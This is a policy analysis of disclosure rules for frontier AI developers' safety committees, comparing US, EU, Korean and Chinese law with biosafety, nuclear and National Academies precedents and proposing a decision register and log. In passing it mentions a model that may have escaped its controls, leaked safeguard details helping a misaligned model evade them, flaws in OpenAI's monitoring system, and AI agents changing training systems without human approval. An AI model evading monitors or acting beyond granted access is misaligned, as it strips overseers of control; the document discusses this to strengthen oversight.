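New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds little about committees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to the state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that legislators originally passed would have required each company to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The public would then have known whom to question, but still not what a committee had decided. CalMatters reports that Illinois also has a law similar to California's.

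Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks. They can meet the oversight requirement, for example, by giving the job to a specific board committee, such as a risk committee.

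Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send the office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the European market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the model's risks and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice informed the decision. This rule comes closest of those covered here to requiring an account of a single decision, although a company could describe the decision without recording who voted against it.

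The public sees much less, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its European safety framework, so the AI Office should have a fuller version. The office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it can ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules.

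OpenAI has met the oversight requirement by having the board of OpenAI Ireland, rather than the SSC, oversee these risks for European purposes, which California's attorney general might not expect. A European official who asked for the oversight body's records could therefore get the Irish board's minutes and learn nothing about the SSC, which can halt a release.

### Securities law, tax returns and shareholders

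US securities rules require publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to describe each year the board's role in overseeing risk. They must also say who sits on their audit, nominating and compensation committees and how many times each met. No equivalent rule covers a safety committee. Since 2023 companies have also had to identify any board committee that oversees cybersecurity risk and explain how it learns about threats, so they would have to disclose a safety committee that had that job. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, but the board's discussion of it can stay private.

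In December 2025, an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended that companies disclose which board or committee, if any, oversees their use of AI. According to Mondaq, the committee cited a finding that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI, although 60% considered AI a material risk. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, responded by warning against new disclosure rules for every "new thing".

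If OpenAI sells shares to the public, existing rules might require it to disclose more about the SSC than SB 53 does. Public companies generally have to file copies of important contracts they have signed with major shareholders, and the Foundation is a major shareholder. The unpublished contract that gives the SSC its approval right could therefore become public, although OpenAI could redact terms that were both confidential and immaterial to investors.

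The Foundation's tax return may also show whether the SSC keeps minutes. American charities state on their public return, Form 990, whether they kept timely records of meetings held by the board and by each committee with authority to act for the board. That would include the SSC if it counts as one of those committees.

Under Delaware company law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, may inspect the minutes of a company's board and its committees, though the company can insist on confidentiality. An investor in OpenAI's for-profit company could use this right to see what the company's board knew about the Hugging Face tests. The SSC's minutes belong to the Foundation, which has no shareholders, so this right does not cover them.

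| Law | Would it reveal a subcommittee? | Would it reveal a single decision? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | To the public, if the company names it in the framework | Possibly to the attorney general, through a whistleblower |
| RAISE Act | To the public, if the company names it in the framework | Not normally |
| EU code | To the AI Office, if it has a formal role in managing risk | To the AI Office, in the report on each model |
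| Securities rules | To the public, if it is a board committee that oversees cybersecurity | Only if the decision is important enough to investors |
| Form 990 | No | No |
| Delaware inspection right | To a shareholder, if it is a committee of the company's board | To a shareholder, through the minutes |

A staff-level working group under the SAG could fall outside every row of this table. If three engineers draft the SAG's recommendation and the SAG approves it unchanged, the company can truthfully report that the SAG reviewed the model.

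### The federal bills and the White House accord

Three proposals in Congress would regulate frontier models, but their main provisions do not concern committees. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

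Those evaluators would be in the best position to learn that executives had rejected a committee's advice, but the bill could ensure this only if it gave them a right to the committee's papers as well as the models. Even then, the public might have to rely on the regulator's account. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of confidentiality.

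None of the three proposals is law. The White House accord is already in effect and commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Under the accord, companies would set up new board committees, which outsiders could ask about by name. Failing to set one up would not be illegal, though it would break the company's promise to the President.

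SB 53 could give the accord some indirect force in California. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that its new committee had reviewed its safety controls when the committee had never met, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A company that said nothing about the committee would not face that claim.

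Federal policy could also weaken California's rules. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them directly if the White House task force's reporting standards qualified. President Trump's December 2025 executive order also seeks a uniform national AI policy, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes as a threat to SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could pass a law that overrides SB 53.

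### Legal limits on forcing disclosure

A legislature that wanted to require more than these laws do would first have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services. They are much stricter when a rule makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

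Two rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states suggest that a disclosure law may violate the First Amendment if it pushes companies to take positions on controversial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it objected to a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material.

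A safety committee's members, meeting dates and decisions are facts about the company, so a rule requiring a developer to publish them should be easier to defend than one requiring the committee to publish its opinion on whether a model might cause a catastrophe. California would defend the second rule by arguing that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a technical question about a product, unlike the meaning of hate speech. The argument is good, but neither 2024 case settles it.

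Trade secrets are property, so a government that reveals them may owe compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could have a claim if a federal agency disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had no claim for data it submitted knowing that the agency might disclose it. A disclosure rule is therefore safer if it applies to future records and warns companies in advance. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. Another California law, SB 53, reduces the risk further by letting companies redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted text for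 five years, so an investigator can check whether a redaction was honest.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made for legal advice. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), it can cover employees' communications with company lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo to the SSC about liability for a delayed launch is probably privileged, but the meeting's date, its attendees and the decision to delay the launch are not, even if a lawyer took the minutes. Privilege is a bigger obstacle to voluntary cooperation. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. A developer facing lawsuits therefore has a reason to withhold its lawyers' account of an incident even from a regulator it trusts.

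Developers can justify withholding details that would help an attacker, such as an unrepaired weakness in a testing system. SB 53 allows redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer with a classified Pentagon contract could therefore keep much of its committee's review secret. OpenAI would find it harder to justify not saying whether the SSC had reviewed the contract at all.

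## Private committees that already work under public disclosure rules

Like AI developers, universities that experiment on viruses and utilities that run nuclear reactors have secrets to protect. American universities still post the minutes of the committees that review their genetic experiments, and a Californian utility reports on its reactors at the public meetings of an outside safety committee. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government, publish summaries of what their committees discuss in private. South Korea lets companies decide whether to have an AI ethics committee, while China requires many companies to report on these committees to the state, but not to the public.

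In the American cases, the government had specific leverage over the institution, such as a grant or a settlement. A frontier developer may not be subject to similar leverage, so the source of each duty matters as much as its wording.

### Biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee reviews experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, such as moving a gene from one virus to another, and decides whether the precautions are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does a similar job for new models, but it can only advise, while a biosafety committee can refuse approval.

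These committees exist because of guidelines the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects NIH doesn't fund, or risk losing its NIH money. A company that takes no NIH money can usually ignore them. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires companies to get a permit and follow the guidelines regardless of who funds the work. SB 53 prevents California cities from doing the same for AI.

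Until 2025, people who wanted a committee's minutes had to ask for them. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for theirs and reported that many refused or had committees that rarely met.

For meetings held on or after June 1, 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) now requires institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting on a public website as soon as the committee has approved them and the institution has made any permitted redactions. Older minutes are still available on request. NIH publishes the roster of every registered committee, with each member's name and role.

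NIH's list of committees makes the rule much easier to check, because an outsider can look for the minutes of each committee on it. Nobody outside OpenAI has a full list of the groups that review its models.

Nobody appears to have made that count nationally, but individual universities are complying. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page lists ten meetings between June 2025 and March 2026. Virginia Tech's *Oct. 14, 2025 Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list each member's specialty, identify a local member with no ties to the university, and include a link for joining the meeting online. Portland State University's *Meeting Minutes* page has minutes for July 2026, so the duty still seems to be in force. The same page includes a statement that the committee has not met in 2026, which is probably out of date.

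The weakness of these rules is that minutes can come out late. NIH set no deadline for approving them, and committees usually do so at their next meeting. At Kansas State, people might have waited about five weeks for the minutes of the June 26, 2025 meeting, because the next one was on July 31. A committee that meets twice a year could take six months, and the experiment might be over by then.

Institutions also make their own redactions. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) understood the rule to let it remove a project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, campus security, or national security. Portland State's looser wording allows it to redact "confidential" information. Although these committees discuss work that could make people ill, NIH did not accept that as a reason for withholding whole sets of minutes.

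NIH's guidance does not let a subcommittee or the chair approve an experiment on the full committee's behalf. Two members can study a proposal beforehand, and the posting rule does not cover their conversation, but the full committee has to make the decision at a meeting that produces minutes. If OpenAI followed this rule, three engineers could still draft the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in private, but the group would have to record its discussion of the draft.

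NIH encourages institutions to open their biosafety committee meetings to the public, but few people may want to attend. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record that nobody from the public had asked to attend. For a committee with a technical subject, posted minutes probably reach more people than open meetings.

### The Diablo Canyon committee

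Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant. In 1988 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a settlement about how much the company could charge customers for the plant. The settlement also created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which still holds public meetings near the plant.

PG&E could not easily refuse, because the state controlled what the company could charge. Federal law leaves the regulation of nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is probably why California settled for a committee that can inspect and recommend but cannot give orders. In 2022 state legislators required the committee to continue at least until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage (California Public Utilities Code section 712.1).

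#### Who sits on it

The governor, the state attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one of the three members for a three-year term. They choose from a list drawn up by the CPUC's president, after the public has had a chance to comment on the applicants.

The independence rules in the committee's charter, reproduced in PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023), exclude candidates who received $500 or more from PG&E in the previous year or who hold $2,000 or more of its shares. They also exclude anyone who has testified for or against the company in licensing or CPUC proceedings about the plant.

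These tests would be awkward to apply to AI developers. A researcher who left a developer two years ago would pass the income test but might have to sell nearly all her shares. The ban on former witnesses would exclude some of the people who know most about a company's safety record.

Public comment does not decide who gets the seat. In 2026 the candidates were Per Peterson, a Berkeley professor who had served since 2004, and Michael Quinn, a nuclear consultant. CPUC's *Resolution E-5460* (2026) records six comments supporting Quinn, including two from the campaign groups Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and one supporting Peterson. Peterson also works part-time for Kairos Power, a reactor developer. The CPUC found that neither man had a conflict of interest and sent both names to the governor, who could choose either.

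#### What it can see and what it must publish

Every quarter, PG&E must give the committee the operating reports it asks for, including records of emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure and significant events. Members may inspect the site, and PG&E must make sure its employees and contractors cooperate. OpenAI's outside assessors have no comparable right.

The committee sends its annual report to PG&E first. The company has 45 days to reply in writing, and its reply becomes part of the report, which then goes to the CPUC, the governor, the attorney general and the Energy Commission. Any of these four may ask the NRC to make PG&E adopt a recommendation, and PG&E may oppose the request. Readers can therefore see which recommendations the company accepted and the reasons it gave for rejecting the others.

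PG&E can mark information as confidential if its release might harm the business. If somebody requests that information under California's public records law, the committee must tell PG&E and defend any right to withhold it. Disputes between the committee and PG&E about confidentiality go to binding arbitration. This is better than letting PG&E decide alone, but the arbitrator hears only from PG&E and the committee, not from the person who wants the information.

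The charter requires the committee to follow California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act and to broadcast its meetings. The committee scheduled three two-day meetings in 2026. At the February meeting, PG&E staff gave presentations on repairs and maintenance, according to KCBX (2026). In June, the NRC was due to present its annual assessment of the plant in a ten-minute slot (NRC, 2026).

The committee does much of its detailed work between meetings. It sends members and consultants on fact-finding visits to the plant, and the public sessions include reports on what they found, according to KPRL, a local radio station. People can ask questions at the sessions or by email. Two of the three members make a quorum, so they could not privately discuss what they had seen without breaking the open-meeting law. But one member can visit with consultants, and the public then hears an account of the visit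 afterwards but not the conversations at the plant.

The charter's formula caps the committee's ordinary budget at about $1.05 million for 2026, and electricity customers pay for it through their bills. Members receive $10,800 a year, plus $270 an hour for meetings and extra work. OpenAI has not published a budget for its SSC.

PG&E also has its own safety committee, the Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee, with five paid outside consultants who visit the plant at least twice a year. The charter does not open that committee's meetings, although the public committee may ask for reports that bear on safety. California set up a second group with access to the plant and had it work in public, rather than trying to make the company's internal reviewers do so. This is probably the more useful precedent for a developer whose staff might stop speaking frankly in open meetings.

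### The National Academies

The National Academy of Sciences is a private organisation with a charter from Congress. Federal agencies often pay it to assemble expert committees, and for decades it ran them without following FACA.

In the 1990s one of these committees revised the standard guide to the care of laboratory animals, which federal agencies relied on. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued for access to its meetings and records. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997). The court held that agencies had "utilized" the committee in FACA's sense, because the Supreme Court had used the Academy's panels as an example of such a committee in *Public Citizen*.

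Under full FACA coverage, a federal official would have supervised every Academy meeting and could have ended it at any time. The Academy could hardly have given independent advice about an agency on those terms. On December 17, 1997, less than a year after the ruling, Congress excluded the Academy's committees from FACA and gave them lighter rules.

The new rules, now section 1014 of the United States Code's title on government organisation, apply through the agency that wants the advice. It may not use the advice if it managed or controlled the committee, or if the Academy failed to do the following:

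- publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints, and let the public comment before the appointments or immediately after them
- announce the meetings that will be open
- open the meetings at which the committee gathers information from outsiders, and release the papers those outsiders submit
- publish a brief summary of every other meeting, listing the members present, the topics and the materials they received
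- publish the final report, and afterwards the names of the main outside experts who reviewed it in draft

The committee can therefore debate its conclusions in private, but the public can hear the evidence and find out when the debate took place. This arrangement suits a safety committee fairly well, since an outside evaluator could present test results in public and the members could discuss the release in private. But the summaries need not include votes, disagreements or rejected options, so they reveal less than the minutes of a good biosafety committee.

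The Academy decides for itself whether a FOIA exemption justifies closing an information-gathering meeting or withholding a summary. It must publish summaries "as soon as practicable" but has no firm deadline. Congress also did not say in section 1014 who may sue if an agency uses advice produced in violation of the rules.

The rules have a bigger gap for small groups. FACA's definition of an advisory committee mentions subcommittees, but section 1014 refers only to a "committee" that the Academy creates. If three members of a fifteen-person committee draft a chapter by themselves, the Academy could argue that no committee meeting took place and that it owes the public no summary. The duty to hear evidence in public also does not cover information from the Academy's own officials, employees or agents, so the committee could ask a staff member to interview ten companies and report back privately.

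Congress set even looser rules for the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government works. The academy must follow the rules on appointments, notice and final reports, but it does not have to open its evidence sessions to the public or summarise its private ones.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. The Academies routinely post members' names and biographies and invite comments, but this does not guarantee that members disclose their interests. In 2017 the researchers Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab were able to check an Academies committee on genetically engineered crops because its members' names were public. They found that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts that the committee's report did not disclose.

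### Company ethics committees in South Korea and China

South Korea and China have both passed rules about ethics committees inside AI companies. These rules are the closest match in subject, but neither set makes much information public.

#### South Korea's voluntary committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 28 allows companies, universities and research bodies to set up their own AI ethics committees, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that forms a committee must include at least one outsider but otherwise decides how the committee works. Article 28 does not require registering the committee, reporting to a ministry or publishing minutes, and it has no rule about subgroups.

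The committees are meant to help companies follow national ethics principles. The government issued those principles on August 21, 2026, so any committee formed in the Act's first seven months had only older guidelines to work with. It is too early to say how many companies have formed one. A company can meet the Act's compulsory duties, such as its rules for high-impact AI and for labelling some AI-generated content, without an ethics committee.

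#### China's registered committees

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) require companies and other organisations to have a review committee if their AI research involves sensitive ethical areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people from other organisations. At least five must attend an ordinary review, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision.

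In April 2026 ten Chinese government departments added AI-specific rules, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Geopolitechs reads them as requiring every company that develops AI to have a committee. The duty is probably narrower, because the new rules refer back to the 2023 rules and direct organisations without a committee to an outside review centre.

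Under the 2023 rules, a company must register its committee's members, charter and working rules on a national platform within 30 days of forming the committee. It must also register any project on a government list of higher-risk activities within 30 days of approving it. The company must report on these projects and submit an annual report on the committee's work. Annual reports are due by March 31. The science ministry and other departments share the information, so the government can learn both that a committee exists and what it decided about a listed project. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* contains a full copy of the rules.

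As with the EU code, regulators see far more than the public, which has no matching right to see the reports. The 2023 rules call for the review system and its procedures to be public, but they forbid members to disclose technical secrets or unpublished information without permission.

The list covers systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. After the company's committee approves a project on the list, a government-organised panel of outside experts must review the approval within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The inclusion of systems that can sway public opinion shows that the government is protecting its control of public debate as well as people's safety, which is a good reason not to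 copy the whole list.

A company may not need the outside panel if its system already goes through another government registration or approval process that includes ethical requirements. This can happen with generative AI services, so some of the best-known products may be exempt.

China's treatment of small review groups is the most useful part for rule-writers elsewhere. Two members may review a project by themselves if its risks are no greater than those of everyday life, it involves only a minor change to an approved plan, or it is a routine follow-up. The full committee must review the project if either member has doubts, the two disagree, or they want to reject it. A chair can still choose two members who are likely to agree, so the safeguard works better if the company also records who chose them.

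The rules also set a procedure for emergencies. A committee should normally finish an urgent review within 72 hours, or within 36 if the project then goes to the outside experts.

Little is known about compliance. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Companies formed under the new rules will file their first annual reports in 2027. Unless the government publishes figures, outsiders will not know how many filed or whether any committee rejected a project.

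### What a frontier developer could copy

A developer could adopt many of these practices now, without a new law. The table separates the practices it could adopt on its own from those that would need someone else's authority.

| Practice | Already used by | Could a developer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish members' names and roles | Biosafety committees, National Academies | Yes |
| Publish redacted minutes, or summaries of private meetings | Biosafety committees, National Academies | Yes |
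| Send disagreements in a small group to the full committee | China | Yes |
| Publish recommendations with the company's written reply | Diablo Canyon | Yes |
| Give outsiders access to records and staff | Diablo Canyon | Yes, but it could withdraw the access later |
| Let public officials appoint the members | Diablo Canyon | Only if the officials agree |
| Have a government panel re-examine an approval | China | No |

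Publishing the names of senior staff would do the least harm. Junior members of a group like the SAG might reasonably fear harassment, so a company could publish their roles instead. It would need to redact minutes more heavily than most universities do, to keep unrepaired weaknesses secret, but it could usually still publish the date, the attendance, the decision and the number of dissenters.

Making any of this compulsory is harder, because the American precedents depend on pressures that may be missing.

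Public funding gives the government strong influence over universities, many of which could not replace their NIH grants. A federal agency that buys AI models could likewise require the seller to publish its safety committee's minutes. But a developer that earns most of its revenue from private customers could turn the contract down, and one that accepted might agree to publish only the minutes about the model it was selling.

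No American government licenses frontier models or sets their prices, so a state cannot bargain with a developer as California did with PG&E. It can still bargain over a lawsuit or a restructuring. California's memorandum with OpenAI came about that way, and Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face incident could lead to another agreement. If it does, he could ask for terms already tested at Diablo Canyon, including outside appointments, access to records and written replies. However, a settlement would bind only OpenAI and not its competitors.

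The National Academies' rules suggest a way to encourage disclosure without a grant, a licence or a lawsuit. If federal officials want to rely on the board committees' reviews under the White House accord, they could refuse to use any from a committee whose members and meeting summaries are secret. Companies that want their reviews to count in their favour would have a reason to comply, though those that don't care whether the government uses their reviews could ignore the condition.

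## Writing and checking a disclosure rule for a developer's committees

A government with leverage over a frontier developer must still decide what to make the company disclose. A biosafety committee's minutes are useful because NIH requires the committee to exist and to approve experiments in full session. No American law requires a developer to have a staff-level safety committee, so a company required to publish such a committee's minutes could hold fewer meetings.

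A disclosure rule is harder to avoid if it applies to decisions rather than committees. A developer can easily dissolve a committee, but it can't stay in business without training, using and releasing models. If it must record who approved each of these steps, the requirement applies whether a committee approved the step in a meeting or one executive approved it by text message.

### Why a rule about meetings fails inside a company

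Companies often rearrange their committees. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. By April 2025 OpenAI's main safety policy relied on the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. A disclosure rule that named the joint board in 2023 would not have covered either of them, or decisions about training, which the board did not handle.

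Directors can also usually act without meeting if they all sign a document, which is called "unanimous written consent". Not For Private Gain reports that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit set out the SSC's authority in such a consent, so a rule covering only meetings could have missed that decision.

Suppose a developer has a 12-member safety group that makes 40 decisions a year. The full group makes 10 of them, three-person panels make 24, and one executive makes six alone. A quorum is seven, so a rule covering meetings of a quorum applies to only 10 decisions. A rule that also covers panel meetings applies to 34, and a rule that covers decisions instead of meetings applies to all 40.

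The difference grows if the company reacts to the rule:

| Rule covers | As the company works now | Panels' decisions move to single executives | Full group's decisions move to panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings of a quorum | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Meetings of the group or any panel | 34 | 10 | 34 |
| Decisions | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The company might have good reasons for either change, since three specialists can review a minor update faster than twelve people can. But the executive's six decisions could easily be the year's most important, because an executive acting alone can reject the group's advice.

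Counting decisions also has a weakness, because a company could approve a whole year of model updates as one "programme" and record a single decision. The rule should therefore require a record each time the company takes a listed action, however it approved that action.

### Which decisions the rule should cover

A developer should have to make a record whenever it does any of the following:

- starts a training run above a set size, or resumes training or testing after a safety incident
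- lets staff or AI agents use a new model for internal work
- releases a model, or substantially changes one it has released
- rejects a safeguard that a safety committee recommended, or goes ahead despite a written safety objection
- keeps a model running after staff report that it may have escaped its controls

Training, internal use and release all leave evidence that is independent of committees. A large training run occupies thousands of chips, someone has to grant staff access to a new model, and customers notice a release. An investigator can compare this evidence with the company's records.

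OpenAI's existing safety reviews should already produce some of the records a disclosure rule would require. Outsiders know much less about the internal use of models than about their release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that companies may have almost no formal process for deciding whether to use a model internally.

A disclosure rule needs to define "internal use" carefully. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work a model does, such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. The definition includes models that customers can also use, because otherwise a company could give a few customers access to a powerful model and argue that it was no longer internal.

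Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers disclose what proportion of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Unreviewed changes are a problem for a rule about decisions, because an AI agent may make a change that no person approved, and the company could then truthfully claim that nobody decided anything. To prevent this, the rule should hold a named person responsible for what an agent does with the access that person granted.

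The duty to record a choice to keep a model running comes from the Hugging Face incident. A rule covering only training, internal use, release and overrides would not have required a record of the June choice to let the test continue, unless somebody had objected in writing. The July restart would have needed a record because it followed an incident.

### A register of bodies and their powers

The register is a public list of every committee, panel and person authorized to make one of these decisions. It should state what each can decide, who gave it that power, who can overrule it and who its members are, listing junior staff by role instead of name. The company should update the register within seven days of any change and keep the old versions online.

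The register would have some force if the rule also said that nobody may make a covered decision unless the register lists them as having that power. In the example, the panels and the executive would have to be listed before they could make their 30 decisions. If the company let an unlisted panel make a covered decision, it would break the rule immediately, and nobody would have to prove what the panel had discussed.

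Companies' safety policies are a poor substitute because they go out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was 17 months old when Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The text did not reflect the SSC's move to the nonprofit's board or the SSC's power to stop a model's deployment. Someone who relied on it would have misunderstood who made the final decision on a release.

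New York could try a register without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Large developers must already file disclosure statements with the state, but renew them only every two years, which is too slow for a register. Requiring developers to list who makes decisions is well within the department's power. They would be more likely to challenge a rule requiring them to disclose votes and dissents.

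A register shows only formal power. If three panel members always do what the chief executive wants, the register still lists the panel as the decision-maker.

### A log of decisions, votes and dissents

Each decision needs a log entry, which the company should complete before it acts, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The entry should give the date, the model, the action, who decided, the votes, any dissent and any recommended safeguard that the decision-maker rejected. It should also give the name and version number of the policy that applied. OpenAI has two overlapping safety policies that may define catastrophic risk differently, so an outsider could not otherwise tell which test the model had passed.

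The entry should include the result that would have changed the committee's decision, as well as the actual result. In a review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) found that the company had not published clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High". OpenAI explained that it used "a holistic process" drawing on test results, threat models and available safeguards. Some judgment of this kind is probably unavoidable, but a committee that does not decide beforehand what would count as failure can explain away almost any result.

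Recording dissent may discourage it, as the prospect of published transcripts seems to have done among newcomers at the Federal Reserve. Staff at a developer may have more to lose, because the person they contradict may also set their pay. The company could publish the vote without names and send the full dissent only to a regulator and the board committee that oversees safety. For three-person panels, where outsiders could more easily guess who voted no, it could publish a quarterly total, such as five split votes in 24 decisions.

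None of this hides a dissenter's identity from her managers, who may have been in the room. But if they punish her for objecting, a regulator will already have her objection. The harder problem, which careful drafting can't prevent, is a chair who persuades two doubters to make the vote unanimous so that the log shows no dissent.

Lawyers will also shape the log. A company that expects lawsuits has a strong incentive to write that the group "considered all relevant factors", which is uninformative. The best remedy is to attach documents that existed before the vote, such as the safety staff's first recommendation and the test report they relied on, though lawyers can still advise staff to write less from the start. A legislature could encourage frankness by barring private plaintiffs from using dissents as evidence of negligence, but this seems unwise because people harmed by a model might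 then lose the best proof that the company had known about the danger.

### Who sees each part, and when

Not everyone needs the whole entry. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public general or redacted summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. They were writing about models in internal use, but the same division would work for a log of decisions:

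| Part of the entry | Public | Regulator | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, action, decision-maker and vote | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes |
| Dissents | One-sentence summary | Full text and names | Full text and names |
| Test results | Summary | Full report | Full report and raw data |
| Weaknesses not yet fixed | That one exists | General description | Details, on the company's premises |
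| Earlier drafts and messages | No | On request | A sample, on the company's premises |

Leaked details of a developer's safeguards could help attackers, or help a misaligned model evade the safeguards. A regulator's collection of every company's unrepaired weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies, so in the table those details stay with the company.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research have already worked under similar conditions. Each sent one researcher to a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11, 2026, and both researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the company's premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This makes it harder to take files away, but an assessor can still remember what she read and later join a rival, which AI companies worry about.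 No arrangement removes that risk entirely, but it is smaller when she reads a record of who decided what than when she reads the tests themselves. An assessor checking decisions should therefore ask for as little technical detail as the job allows.

Dividing the information also makes it hard for the public to know how much is missing, as California's allegations about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggest. Requiring a company to publish the number of entries it withholds would at least let people know how much they aren't seeing.

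#### Choosing the assessor

Outside assessors can easily be given more material than they can read. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another group investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that there was so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A log would give assessors an index from which to choose a decision and ask for the papers behind it.

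An assessor is more credible if the company didn't choose her. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. The final version dropped this requirement. OpenAI has picked its own assessors and says their work supports its promise under the White House accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, so on OpenAI's reading, a company could apparently satisfy the accord without any outsider checking its committees' decisions.

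#### The delay before publication

The developer should send each entry to a regulator within 72 hours, the period New York allows for incident reports, but should report an override immediately. Publication can wait until the model's release or 90 days after the decision, whichever comes first. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting internal models' test scores at least every 90 days.

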